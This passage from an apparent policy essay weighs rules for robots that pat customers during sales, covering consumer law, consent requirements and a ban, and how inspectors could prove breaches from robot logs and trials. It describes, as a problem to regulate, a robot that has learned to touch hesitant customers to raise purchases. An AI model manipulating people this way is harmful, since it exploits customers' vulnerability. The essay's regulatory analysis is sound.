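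Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, makes a similar argument in an interview in 法治日报's *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). Zhang argues that companies should not exploit users' illness or age to get them to spend unreasonably, and should specially assess any design that might lead to heavy spending. Zhang also rejects the excuse that the machine acted by itself.

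Zhang points out that a company sued over its handling of personal data has to prove it was not at fault. That would help a customer whose recorded reactions the company had used without permission, but not one who complained only about the robot's pat. Zhang also wants companies to ask for separate consent before they train models on people's data, so buying or switching on a robot would not count as agreeing to the training.

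### Three remedies

Lawmakers who want to do more could enforce general consumer law more strictly, require consent before a robot touches someone, or ban non-functional touch during a sale.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General consumer law | Lies, pressure and the exploitation of vulnerable people, by whatever means | A polite pat with a small effect | Slow cases with uncertain results |
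| Consent rule | Any touch that the customer did not agree to, whether or not it sells anything | Influence on people who say yes | Interruptions, and answers that people give without thinking |
| Ban during a sale | Every pat while the customer is choosing, with no need to show an effect | Touch before or after the sale, as well as words and tone of voice | The loss of harmless gestures, and disputes about what a task requires |

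General consumer law is useful because a company cannot escape it by changing its method of persuasion. If pats became illegal and the robot switched to pleading, the same rules on undue influence would apply. The weakness is that a regulator has to prove effects case by case, and nobody has measured how a robot's pat affects purchases. By the time a court ruled that one kind of pat was aggressive, a software update could have replaced it with another.

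A rule requiring robots to ask before touching customers protects people who hate being touched, even if touch does not increase sales. It protects less against persuasion, since a touch may still influence people who agreed to it. Asking takes a modest amount of time, almost 1,400 hours for a million customers if the question takes five seconds. A rule that let customers start the contact themselves would save most of that time.

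A ban during the sale would run from the robot's first recommendation until the customer had paid or left. It would treat a robot more harshly than a friendly waiter, as those who see the pat as ordinary conduct would object. But customers would lose little, because the robot could still touch them when a task required it, and the company would lose at most what the pats would have earned.

The ban works less well at home, where a sale has no clear beginning. A robot might hug its owner in the evening and suggest an upgrade at breakfast. Lawmakers could forbid any offer within 24 hours of a hug, but an owner who hugs the robot every day would then never receive an offer, so it would be simpler to limit selling directly.

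Of the three, the ban seems the best specific rule for shops, mainly because it requires the least work from inspectors. A consent requirement could cover touch at other times, such as when a customer arrives. General consumer law would still have to cover everything the robot says.

### Proving a breach from the robot's records

An inspector enforcing the ban would need a record of each contact and of the conversation around it. A single log entry would be nearly enough to establish a breach if it showed that the robot recommended the 400-yuan pan at 14:03:07 and touched the customer's forearm with its left hand at 14:03:09, with a force of two newtons, and that the customer paid at 14:06.

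The company might answer that the robot was handing over a pan. The robot's joint sensors can help check this, because the load on the arm drops when an object leaves the hand, by about 15 newtons for a 1.5-kilogram pan. If the load stayed the same throughout, the robot gave the customer nothing. The log should also record which movement the software commanded, so inspectors can distinguish a planned pat from a collision.

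For a consent rule, the inspector would compare each touch with the customer's answer. Checking every recording would take too long, but a random sample can show a lot. If a share *b* of all touches lacks consent, the chance that a random sample of *n* touches contains no breach is

(1 − b)ⁿ

If 1% of touches lacked a clear yes, an inspector who listened to 300 randomly chosen exchanges would have about a 5% chance of hearing a clear yes in all of them. An inspector who does hear one in all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate of breaches is below 1%. The sample would not show whether people understood what they were agreeing to.

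General consumer law requires evidence that the pat changed decisions, and ordinary sales records can be badly misleading about that. Suppose a robot has learned to pat customers who hesitate. Of these customers, 6% would buy an extra without a pat, and 8% buy one with it. The robot doesn't pat confident customers, 14% of whom buy the extra. Comparing the 8% with the 14% in the sales records would suggest that the pat put people off, although it raised sales among the customers who received it.

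A regulator could avoid this problem by having the company switch off the pat for a random half of the hesitant customers. The trial would need about 5,100 hesitant customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6% to 8%. A fleet like ASD's, with about 31,800 customers a day, could finish within a day if one in six hesitated. If the company had already run such a trial, the results would be the best evidence available and would also show that managers knew about the effect.

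All of this assumes that the log is complete. Inspectors could visit as ordinary customers, note the time of every touch and then check for it in the log. If they received 30 pats and found all 30, they could be fairly confident that the log missed no more than about one touch in ten. The Chinese plan would give every humanoid an identifier that nobody can alter, and one of the eight other standards planned alongside it concerns data recording. The identifier would show which robot touched the customer. The log would also need to show which version of the software was running, because an update can change a robot's behaviour.

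Inspectors want companies to keep records, but privacy rules push companies to delete them, and the planned ethics standard would set time limits for deletion. Storing records of touch separately from video would resolve most of this conflict. To enforce a ban, inspectors need only the time and force of each touch, the movement the robot was ordered to make, and the stage of the sale, all of which can be recorded without the customer's face or name. A consent rule is harder to reconcile with privacy because the best proof that a customer said yes is a recording of their voice.
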